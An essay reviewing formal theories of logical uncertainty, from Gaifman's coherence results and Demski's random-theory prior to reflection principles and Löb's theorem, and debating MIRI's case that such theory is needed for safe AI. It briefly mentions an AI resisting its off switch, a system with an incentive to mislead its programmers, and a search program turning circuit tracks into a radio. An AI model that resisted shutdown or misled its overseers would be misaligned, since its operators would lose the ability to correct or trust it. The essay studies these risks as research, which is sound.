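# Formal theories of logical uncertainty and whether they help align advanced AI

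## Probability for unproved mathematics: the problem and the first results, 1964 to 2013

Logical uncertainty is doubt about a claim whose truth follows from what a reasoner already accepts but which the reasoner has not worked out. In the standard example, the definition of pi determines its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it. As Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten, even though the digit is not random. A more practical example is a computer program. An engineer can have a program's full source code and every input it will ever receive, and still not know whether it will ever crash. Running the program would eventually reveal a crash if there is one, but if it runs forever without crashing, no amount of waiting can confirm that.

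Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of doubt, as statisticians and philosophers have known since at least 1950. From about 2013, some AI safety researchers took up the problem because they believed trustworthy AI would need a theory of such doubt. Other researchers have disputed ever since whether the resulting theorems are relevant to AI as people build it.

### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of consequences

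Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, separate the two kinds of ignorance with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Suppose an observer knows which algorithm the computer runs but is unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer did not see, or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which the observer has never worked out. The observer could work out the digit by thinking harder, without observing anything new, but could not work out how the coin landed that way.

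Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, works well for the coin. Mathematicians act as if a similar rule applied to the digit. Yuan notes that before anyone has tried dividing a very large number N by anything, a reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, because that is how often primes occur among numbers of that size. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Textbook probability theory doesn't determine how much they should have raised it.

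### Proof, independence and computability

A formal theory starts from axioms, sentences that its users accept without argument. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A sentence with a proof is a theorem, and a sentence whose negation has a proof is refutable. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Whole numbers can encode source code and the contents of a computer's memory, so PA can express claims about programs. Whenever a program halts with some output, PA proves that it does, since a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof.

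Many sentences are undecided only in the sense that nobody has settled them yet, like the one about the digit of pi, which a long enough calculation would settle. Others are independent of PA, which means that PA can prove neither the sentence nor its negation. Take a program that checks every possible PA proof in turn and crashes if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program never crashes, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that it never crashes. In general, PA can prove any true claim that a program crashes, but not every true claim that a program never crashes.

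A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. A program can list the theorems of PA, but no program can determine for every sentence whether it is on the list. Computable approximability is a weaker condition. It requires only a program that prints an endless series of guesses converging to the right value, and the program need not indicate when it has reached that value. Much of the early work on logical uncertainty depends on the difference between these two conditions.

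### Coherence, and why it brings omniscience

The logician Haim Gaifman studied probabilities on sentences in 1964, and later work takes its notion of coherence from there. In Yuan's version an assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it meets three conditions, where ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence, ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not":

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
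- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

An assignment is coherent over PA if it also gives each of PA's axioms probability 1. The conditions for coherence have a well-known defence based on betting. Someone whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that are each fair by those probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) traces this defence to work that Bruno de Finetti began in the late 1920s.

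The trouble appears in a few lines. Putting ⊤ for φ in the last condition gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1, so a contradiction has probability 0. Let φ now be any theorem of PA. Its proof is finite and so uses finitely many axioms. Call their conjunction A. Each axiom has probability 1, and it follows that A does too. Since A implies φ, the sentence A ∧ ¬φ is a contradiction, and the last condition becomes

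1 = P(A) = P(A ∧ φ) + P(A ∧ ¬φ) = P(A ∧ φ).

But φ is at least as probable as A ∧ φ, so P(φ) = 1.

A coherent reasoner who accepts PA is therefore certain of every theorem of PA, including those whose shortest proofs would not fit in the observable universe. This idealisation is called logical omniscience. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

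Yuan states a theorem, probably Gaifman's, that determines what a coherent reasoner can still doubt. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and others have extra elements larger than every ordinary number. By the theorem, an assignment P is coherent over PA exactly when some probability distribution over models makes P(φ) the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure which model is the right one, and so can doubt independent sentences. Every digit of pi is the same in all the models, so a coherent reasoner has no doubt about any of them.

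### Why no program can be coherent over PA

No computer, however big, can run an omniscient reasoner. To see why, suppose a program could compute the probability of any sentence to within 1/4, under some coherent assignment over PA. Then a programmer could write a second program, D, with access to its own source code (a standard trick). D computes the first program's estimate for the sentence "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

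D always halts, so PA proves whichever output occurs. If D outputs 0, the sentence "D outputs 0" is a theorem with probability 1, so the estimate is at least 3/4, which makes D output 1. If D outputs 1, PA refutes the sentence, so its probability is 0 and the estimate is at most 1/4, which makes D output 0. Both cases are contradictory. The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so better hardware does not help.

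The natural fallback is to approximate a coherent probability assignment. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) studies algorithms that print a sequence of probability assignments, none of them fully coherent, that converges to a coherent one. Convergence alone is a weak requirement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that starts with probability 0 on every sentence, searches through all proofs, and moves each sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, this reasoner gives probability 1 to the theorems and to nothing else. The limit is not coherent, since an independent sentence and its negation both stay at 0. The reasoner is also useless, because it gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and a theory of logical uncertainty has to supply sensible probabilities before then.

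### Relaxing the rules

The first attempts to solve the problem weakened the coherence requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with recognizing the problem in 1950, when he proposed a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet. Good later used the name "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thought alone. Leonard Savage, another statistician, objected that to comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must first compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

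The philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage's puzzle in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He proposed requiring certainty about a logical truth only once the person knows it to be one. Someone can then rationally assign a probability of 1/10 to a value of the digit and move to 0 or 1 after calculating it. This also weakens the Dutch book argument. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can make a sure profit by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, and losing money to a better-informed bookmaker does not seem irrational.

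Without the assumption of logical omniscience, ordinary Bayesian reasoning can be applied to mathematics. The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that, at height zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula was bound to pass this check. If the chance that the formula is wrong and still passes is 0.1, confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, whereas a logically omniscient reasoner could learn nothing from the check.

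Hacking's rule does not determine which probabilities to assign. It allows someone to be 99% sure, for no reason, that the digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues make this their main objection to every proposal that only suspends the laws of probability until someone finds a proof.

Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004 with a version for reasoners with limited resources. As Demski's 2012 paper *Logical Prior Probability* summarises it, this version assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and requires beliefs to be consistent only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set. Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it isn't, so Mersenne's belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1. Any statement follows from that contradiction, but no sane theory should conclude that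 Mersenne was committed to believing every statement.

Hahn uses much the same set-up in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The imagined mathematician keeps a finite set S of sentences in mind, and may doubt any theorem whose proof needs a sentence outside S. This is a believable picture of bounded reasoning, but a great many probability assignments on S are coherent in this restricted sense. The workshop's participants spent their time discussing which of them to prefer.

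### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, had already proposed an answer in the 2012 paper. His method generates a theory at random and defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that the theory contains it. To build the theory, the method draws an endless series of random sentences, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and discards any sentence that contradicts those already kept.

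Demski proves that the resulting probabilities obey the laws. A provable sentence can never contradict a consistent list, so the process is certain to add it eventually, and its probability is 1. A refutable sentence is never added. For any other sentence, the process eventually adds either it or its negation, which excludes the other. The prior also gives every consistent sentence a probability above zero, because any of them might be drawn first.

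The process is not computable, since no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a program that approximates it. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the program draws sentences, spends a time t looking for a contradiction after each, and backs up if it finds one. When A or ¬A appears, it records which, increases t and starts again. The share of runs that end in A converges to the true value, because every inconsistency can be found in finite time. This guarantee is asymptotic, with no stated bound on how long convergence takes. At any moment, the program treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find just as it treats an unprovable sentence, which is roughly how a bounded reasoner should behave.

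Demski did not present the prior as a full solution, and his paper notes one defect in it. The probability of a general rule need not approach 1 as the number of confirmed instances grows without limit. This happens because arithmetic has nonstandard models. In some random theories, every named number fits the rule but some unnamed element breaks it, so checking named numbers can never rule those theories out.

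Participants at the 2013 workshop found a stranger problem with Demski's prior, a discovery Hahn credits to Paul Christiano. Conditioning on exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences being true should give each a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each sentence as it comes up, so after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences it has reached the limit on false ones, and the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ all come out true. Sentences with short descriptions tend to come up early, so their probability stays near 0.5. Simple cases therefore become likely exceptions to a rule merely because they are simple to write down. A reasoner using this prior who learned that 90% of a program's test cases succeed would still give test case 0 about a 50% chance of succeeding.

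Another problem was giving PA itself a probability above zero. PA has an induction axiom for every property that its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms. Suppose a prior treats these as independent and gives each a probability of 0.99. The first hundred are then all true with probability 0.37, the first thousand with probability 0.00004, and the whole infinite set with probability zero. Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability of zero, so a reasoner with this prior will never come to believe PA, whatever it learns. Garrabrant and colleagues state the general requirement that any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should start with a probability above zero, and they credit Demski's paper with first stating it formally.

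The difficulty is smaller in Demski's own language, which has an unlimited supply of spare predicate symbols. One long sentence can use a spare symbol to mean "is true" and so imply all the induction axioms, which no sentence can do in a language with only the symbols of arithmetic. A later modification, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* attributes to Demski, Benja Fallenstein and a colleague, deals with this by drawing random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the list as a whole. A short program can print every induction axiom, so PA gets a non-negligible probability, and the new prior is still approximable. However, *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives an argument, admittedly with a gap at the end, that the new prior predicts ordinary observations less well than one would hope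 from a mixture of all programs.

### Priors that learn general rules, and what they cost

In 2011, the year before Demski's paper, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for mathematical models of ideal agents, and three co-authors presented a different approach at a workshop. Their paper, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012), appeared in a journal in 2013. They wanted a prior that becomes certain of a general rule as confirming instances accumulate. They built on the work of Gaifman and Snir (1982), who had worked out such priors for arithmetic in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*.

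Hutter and colleagues prove exactly when confirming more instances of a rule makes its probability approach 1. Let C(n) be the statement that the first n instances of the rule hold. The rule implies C(n), so the probability of the rule given C(n) is P(rule)/P(C(n)). This ratio approaches 1 exactly when P(rule) is above zero and P(C(n)) converges to P(rule). The Gaifman condition requires the probability of a rule to equal the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts, which rules out theories with unnamed exceptions. Hutter and colleagues name a second requirement, that every possible sentence start with a probability above zero, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Cournot. "Possible" cannot cover every consistent sentence, because some are true only in models with unnamed exceptions, and giving those a positive probability would conflict with the Gaifman condition. They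 therefore restrict it to sentences with a model in which names suffice to tell different functions apart.

Hutter and colleagues use the philosophers' example of black ravens to show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a prior treats the colour of each raven as a separate fair coin toss. After a million black ravens, the next one is still black with probability 1/2. The probability that all ravens are black is zero from the start, so the reasoner is certain that a non-black raven exists, whatever it sees. A prior that assigns probabilities directly only to particular cases, and derives the probabilities of general rules from them, tends to have this problem.

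A prior that satisfies both conditions is easy to define. We list all the sentences that have a suitable model, choose one such model for each, and give the i-th model a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. A reasoner who starts with this prior learns every general rule that has a suitable model. The prior also works for PA, because Hutter and colleagues use a richer logic in which induction is a single axiom about all properties.

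No program can carry out the construction, since no program can decide which sentences have suitable models. Hutter and colleagues say so, call their worked example of a reasoning agent fictitious, and leave approximation as an open problem. That problem has no solution, at least for arithmetic. Suppose an assignment of probabilities is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition. PA settles every claim about particular numbers, so true ones have probability 1 and false ones 0. By the Gaifman condition, a true rule about all numbers then has probability 1, because each of its finite parts does. A false rule has a counterexample, so it has probability 0. The same step works for sentences with two nested quantifiers, then three, and so on, so the assignment gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Anything a program can approximate in the limit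 can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, but Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula defines the set of true sentences.

A more modest prior might learn only the simplest general rules, called Π₁ sentences. These have the form "for every x, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case, as in "this program never crashes". Will Sawin and Demski proved a limit on this approach at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) released the result. If a computable sequence of probability assignments converges to certainty on every true Π₁ sentence, then, under some mild conditions, it converges to disbelief in some true Π₂ sentence. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y", as in "this program halts on every input" or the twin prime conjecture.

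A self-referential sentence shows why. Let Pₙ be the n-th assignment in the sequence, and let ψ be the sentence "for every m there is an n greater than m with Pₙ(ψ) below 1/m". Suppose ψ is false. Then there is an m such that Pₙ(ψ) is at least 1/m for every n greater than m. This is a true Π₁ sentence, so the sequence becomes certain of it. Since it contradicts ψ, the probability of ψ must go to 0, which is impossible if it stays at or above 1/m. So ψ is true, which means that its probability gets arbitrarily close to 0, and the sequence ends up certain that a true sentence is false.

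So no cleverer design could have fixed the failure of Demski's prior to learn general rules. A prior that a program can approximate, and that never becomes certain of a falsehood, must remain uncertain about some true Π₁ sentences. Hutter and colleagues gave up computability so that their prior could learn such rules. Demski kept computability, as did Garrabrant and colleagues later with logical induction. Keeping it seems clearly right for AI purposes, though it means that such a reasoner will remain uncertain about some programs that never crash, however long they run successfully.

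### Three ways a theory could help a real AI

People can easily misunderstand each other about whether this work is useful, because a formal result can apply to real systems in quite different ways.

The most direct use is as an algorithm to run, but nothing from this period is suitable. The prior of Hutter and colleagues cannot be run. Demski's program can, but its user could never know that the numbers it has produced so far are good.

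A theory can also serve as a standard to test systems against. Yuan has this use in mind when comparing logical uncertainty with ordinary Bayesian probability, which few people follow exactly but which provides a standard for judging human reasoning. Some of the early conditions work well as tests. For example, anyone can ask a system for its probabilities on a sentence and on the sentence's negation, and check whether they add up to 1. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't provide a test on its own, because a system could give any finite number of bad answers and still meet the guarantee by giving good ones later.

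A theory can also supply a concept that guides design, even when no theorem is used. An engineer who distinguishes missing facts from consequences not yet worked out will see that a system unsure whether its own code is safe may need more time to think, not more data. This kind of transfer depends least on the mathematics and is the hardest to credit to it, since the engineer might well have had the idea without the theorems.

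## The argument that safe AI needs such a theory, 2013 to 2016

MIRI made most of the case that AI safety depends on a theory of logical uncertainty. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the institute's research agenda, is the fullest statement of it. The agenda first argues that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour later, because a very capable system will meet situations and find plans that its designers never thought of. Its example is a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator and turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant.

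Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers need to know exactly what problem a system should solve and why that system will solve it. Nobody can explain how a system works before it exists, but people can already try to state the problem. They compare this to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program without the idea of the tree. They wanted to describe ideal general reasoning in the way Shannon had described perfect chess play.

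### The general case

Daniel Dewey, who led the technical AI safety work of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and doubted MIRI's conclusion, restated the argument in 2017. By then Open Philanthropy had spent over a hundred hours trying to write down the case for this research. Dewey's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
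2. Designers who have no satisfactory account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI are likely to leave it with aims that lead to catastrophe.
4. So building advanced AI without such an account is likely to end in catastrophe.

Nate Soares of MIRI called this a decent summary but softened the third premise. In his version, many mistakes that look small early in a design make the finished system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. Soares did not think an advanced AI's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe, and he expected that most serious flaws would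 just stop the system from working.

The four premises do not mention logical uncertainty, but Soares and Fallenstein connect the two by pointing out how much reasoning involves it. An AI reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it thinks about the consequences of a plan, the effects of running a program or the implications of an observation. Game theory, Bayesian networks and standard probability theory all assume logical omniscience. In the abstract of a further report, which MIRI released in January 2015, the two researchers called for a better theory as a step towards "highly reliable artificial reasoners".

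This link is weaker than it looks. People and chess programs reason under logical uncertainty without a theory of it. The agenda's claim must therefore be that a system without the theory will be less reliable, but the general argument gives no example of how such a system would fail. Soares acknowledged to Dewey that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was not motivated by a particular accident it foresaw. MIRI had several kinds of failure in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, and expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many of them at once.

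Soares and Fallenstein also argue that this work counts as safety research and that researchers should do it early. They admit that a theory of logical uncertainty could help people build intelligent systems of every kind, safe or not. But they argue that people may manage to build a powerful AI from poorly understood methods and are unlikely to make such an AI safe. They also don't want to leave the theory to an AI. Before anyone had worked out probability theory, they note, it would have been hard to give a machine the task of finding good ways to revise its confidence, because nobody could have said what counted as success.

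### Why study logic if AI will not run on it

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) writes that "practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based", rejecting the view of critics who often took MIRI to be predicting that advanced AI would work by proving theorems. The comments answer twelve reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to assess MIRI's work, including four of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers.

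Soares uses logic for convenience, because mathematicians already have many tools for writing down and manipulating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Researchers can start studying a reasoner that is unsure what programs do by putting probabilities on those claims. The result is a toy model of reasoning with limited powers of deduction, and MIRI's researchers said they would switch to better tools if they found any. They chose problems by imagining that they had a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for the steps in designing a safe AI that they still could not carry out.

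Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, expected even less of the mathematics to be used in real systems. In an email that Soares reprints, Yudkowsky describes progress in AI safety as mostly gains in conceptual clarity, and gives the off switch as an example. People start with the vague thought that an AI might resist being switched off. Then they see that nobody knows how to specify an AI that is indifferent to whether someone presses the switch. Next they find a solution for an AI with unlimited computing power, and only much later one that works with the machine learning methods of the day. Yudkowsky thought that techniques usable in a real AI would have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

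On this account, the research should benefit AI mainly by supplying concepts, the kind of transfer that is hardest to credit to the theorems.

### Principled methods and safety

Soares's main reason for the work was that methods with a sound theoretical basis are likely to be safer than those without one. Classical probability theory helps people design and analyse systems that handle uncertainty about facts. Soares writes that MIRI would be trying to develop it if nobody had invented it, and reasoning about long computations still lacks an equivalent.

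One of Open Philanthropy's advisers partly agreed. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the adviser accepted this point as a valid reason to study logical uncertainty but saw little else that tied it to safety. The adviser also described how the theory might help. A learning system can go badly wrong when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Its designers can guard against this by giving it a far larger set, such as every program up to some great length. But then the system cannot work out what most of its hypotheses imply, and it has to use shortcuts that undo most of the guarantees the designers hoped for. A theory of logical uncertainty might restore some of those guarantees by giving sound estimates of the error from limited computation. The adviser cautioned, however, that even a huge set of hypotheses can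 be subtly wrong, and that it may be better to assume so and build systems that tolerate it.

A different adviser objected that MIRI was formalising perfect reasoning, which is not the same as safe reasoning. A system that misses some pattern in mathematics can still be safe if its confidence is well calibrated, so that claims it holds with 90% confidence are true about 90% of the time. And a system that meets an asymptotic guarantee can still be dangerous today if it is certain of something it has not proved. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers had found that Q-learning, a popular algorithm, systematically overestimates how well things will go, and had then designed a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects the bias.

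Soares agreed that such work was worth doing but thought the machine learning community would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. This is a fair argument about how to divide the work, but it doesn't address the point about asymptotic guarantees, which seems correct to me.

### Choosing an action as estimating a function

Soares also argued that the entire problem of AI is a problem of logical uncertainty. Let f be a function that takes an action the agent might perform next and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the agent performs it. The agent needs to find an action for which f is large. It cannot calculate f, even with a complete description of the world and the laws of physics, because the calculation would amount to simulating the universe. So it has to estimate values that the definition of f already determines, as one might estimate a distant digit of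 pi. On this view, ordinary uncertainty about the physical world consists of uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail and uncertainty about where in the universe one is.

The description is accurate, but it applies equally to systems that already work. Whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Go is a logical fact, settled by the rules. One of the advisers in Open Philanthropy's reviews points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in effect assigns probabilities to such facts. Go also has an analogue of coherence: if the program can win from one position, it should also rate as winning any position from which it can reach that one in a single move. The adviser expected researchers to get stronger results by studying how far a real system like AlphaGo satisfies such conditions, and how this changes as the system grows.

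AlphaGo's success shows that a program can estimate logical facts well without a general theory, but it leaves open whether anyone would know when to trust such estimates outside a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. That question was closer to Soares's concern that nobody knew how to do this kind of estimation correctly, even in principle.

### Trusting a successor, and Löb's theorem

MIRI's most technical argument concerns an AI that designs its own successor or rewrites its own code. If people build a moderately capable AI that then builds a much more capable one, the safety of the second system depends on the first system's judgement. The first system cannot check what its successor will do in every situation because, as Soares and Fallenstein note, a successor that could be checked this way would be no smarter than its designer. The first system therefore has to approve the successor's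 way of reasoning in general, without replaying each step.

An obstacle appears when both systems rely on proof. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers mentions a simple test case, an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Suppose the new version acts only when it has found a proof in PA that the action won't overwrite the file. The old version will install the new one only if it can prove, also in PA, that the new version will never overwrite the file. It can easily prove that every action the new version takes has a PA proof of safety. To conclude that the actions are safe, it must also prove that if PA proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

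Löb's theorem blocks that step. Write Prov(φ) for the sentence of arithmetic that means "PA proves φ". The theorem is:

If PA proves "Prov(φ) → φ", then PA proves φ.

So PA can prove that a sentence is true if PA proves it only when PA can already prove the sentence. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes that a theory cannot establish such self-verification principles in general. The old operating system can therefore rely on the new one only for actions that it could itself prove safe, one by one, which is the work it was meant to avoid.

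Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "Prov(φ) → φ", and add ¬φ to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove φ. PA fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

The old version can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory, PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. It can then approve a new version that uses plain PA. But the new version lacks the extra assumption, so it can approve only successors that use a still weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very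 similar to itself, so that the pattern can repeat.

A reviewer suggested starting with enough extra assumptions for any finite number of generations. Soares accepted that this helps in a sense, but MIRI was not planning to run agents that reason in arithmetic, so picking a large enough number would not solve its problem. MIRI saw the loss of strength from one generation to the next as a symptom of a gap in the theory of self-reference, which the extra assumptions would not fill.

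### The 2013 reflection principle

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, which MIRI described as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no expressive language can define its own truth. Their approach was to let the language express statements about probability instead of truth. Logicians had usually responded to Tarski by building a hierarchy of languages, each able to define truth only for the ones below it, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. The four researchers objected that the second approach leaves many useful statements undefined along with the paradoxes.

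*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the construction. Take a coherent assignment P and add to the language a symbol, also written P, that is meant to stand for it. Inside the language, 'φ' is a name for the sentence φ. Ideally the reasoner would know its own probabilities exactly, so that for all fractions a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

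No assignment of probabilities can satisfy this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the reasoner is certain that it is below 1. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P('G') is below 1, so P(G) must be below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

The solution is to keep only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

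Now let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that and would give G probability 0. If it were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that and would give G probability 1. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it cannot tell whether P(G) is below 0.3, and it gives that a probability of 0.3. The sentence that ruled out the two-way rule now gets probability 1. The reasoner is then certain of something false, that this sentence's probability is below 1, but the error is smaller than any fraction it can name.

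To show that such an assignment exists, Christiano and colleagues take every coherent assignment that is certain of the axioms and match it with the set of assignments that are certain of a correct description of it, to any finite precision. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly. The proof does not show how to compute one. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later gave a version that a program can approximate in the limit, using a method its author calls technical and not fundamental.

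The principle did not solve the problem of successors. It holds for each sentence separately, but the reasoner cannot be certain that it holds for every sentence, because that certainty leads to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a stronger limit, that such a reasoner must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and that a reflection principle holds for all sentences at once. An AI that cannot check its successor's conclusions one at a time needs a general statement of this kind. Even so, the 2013 result showed that some of the old paradoxes depend on demanding exact certainty. *How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach to the same paradoxes, adapting the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth so that a sentence about its own probability need not have an exact value.

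### Reasoners who go by their track record

An adviser in the Open Philanthropy reviews doubted that Löb's theorem would be a problem for practical systems at all. People trust their own reasoning because it has mostly worked, not because they have proved it sound. A mathematician can believe that nearly all published theorems are true because few have turned out wrong. A probabilistic reasoner could judge itself, or a successor, in the same way. Löb's theorem limits when PA can *prove* that its proofs are trustworthy, but it doesn't prevent a reasoner from giving that claim a probability of 0.999. Another adviser expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but do not fundamentally work by proving things.

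Soares replied that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work well either. The paradoxes come from self-reference, which can also occur in systems that don't use logic. Designers who want heuristics that can reason about themselves would therefore benefit from knowing which kinds of self-reference are reliable. Soares and Fallenstein had already noted that many of the obstacles also arise in early probabilistic logics.

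The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the heuristics approximate the reasoner that fails. A system that judges itself by its record does not approximate a theorem-prover that demands a proof of its own soundness, and neither does a mathematician. Soares agreed with most of the first adviser's view, including the expectation that principled probabilistic reasoning would avoid the problem. The remaining difference was that MIRI wanted to prove that it would.

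A track record may also provide too little confidence. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous mistake. The chance that it makes no such mistake is only about 37%. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that something like formal proof might be desirable when the stakes are this high, as it is for autopilot software. But the 37% figure holds only if nobody tests the system or undoes a mistake between rewrites, so this argument depends on the first premise of the general case, that people will be unable to intervene.

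According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong raised the same objection in 2013, a few years before the advisers did. He pointed out that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but he did not show that any such agent would preserve its properties through a series of successors. Avoiding the theorem removes one reason to expect failure but leaves open whether the successors would be safe.

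### What a deterministic program would have done

Another argument comes from decision theory. To choose well, an agent has to compare what would happen under each of its options. But if the agent is a deterministic program, its source code allows only one output. A coherent reasoner who knew the code would give every other output probability 0. It could not then calculate what would happen given one of them, because conditioning on an event of probability 0 means dividing by zero.

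Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Neither can affect the other, so a program using standard causal reasoning treats its copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copies must make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect. Nobody had a satisfactory account of how to reason about such logical connections, particularly when the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or matches the first player's choice only 98% of the time.

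One adviser thought that a theory of "what would happen if" would help the study of logical uncertainty, but that a theory of logical uncertainty would not help decision theory. Soares answered that the agent must be able to assign probabilities to both "my program cooperates" and "my program defects", although one of them is logically impossible. I think this shows that decision theory needs a theory of logical uncertainty, but such a theory isn't enough. Once both sentences have positive probability, the agent can calculate what it would expect upon learning that it cooperates, and that may differ from what cooperating would bring about.

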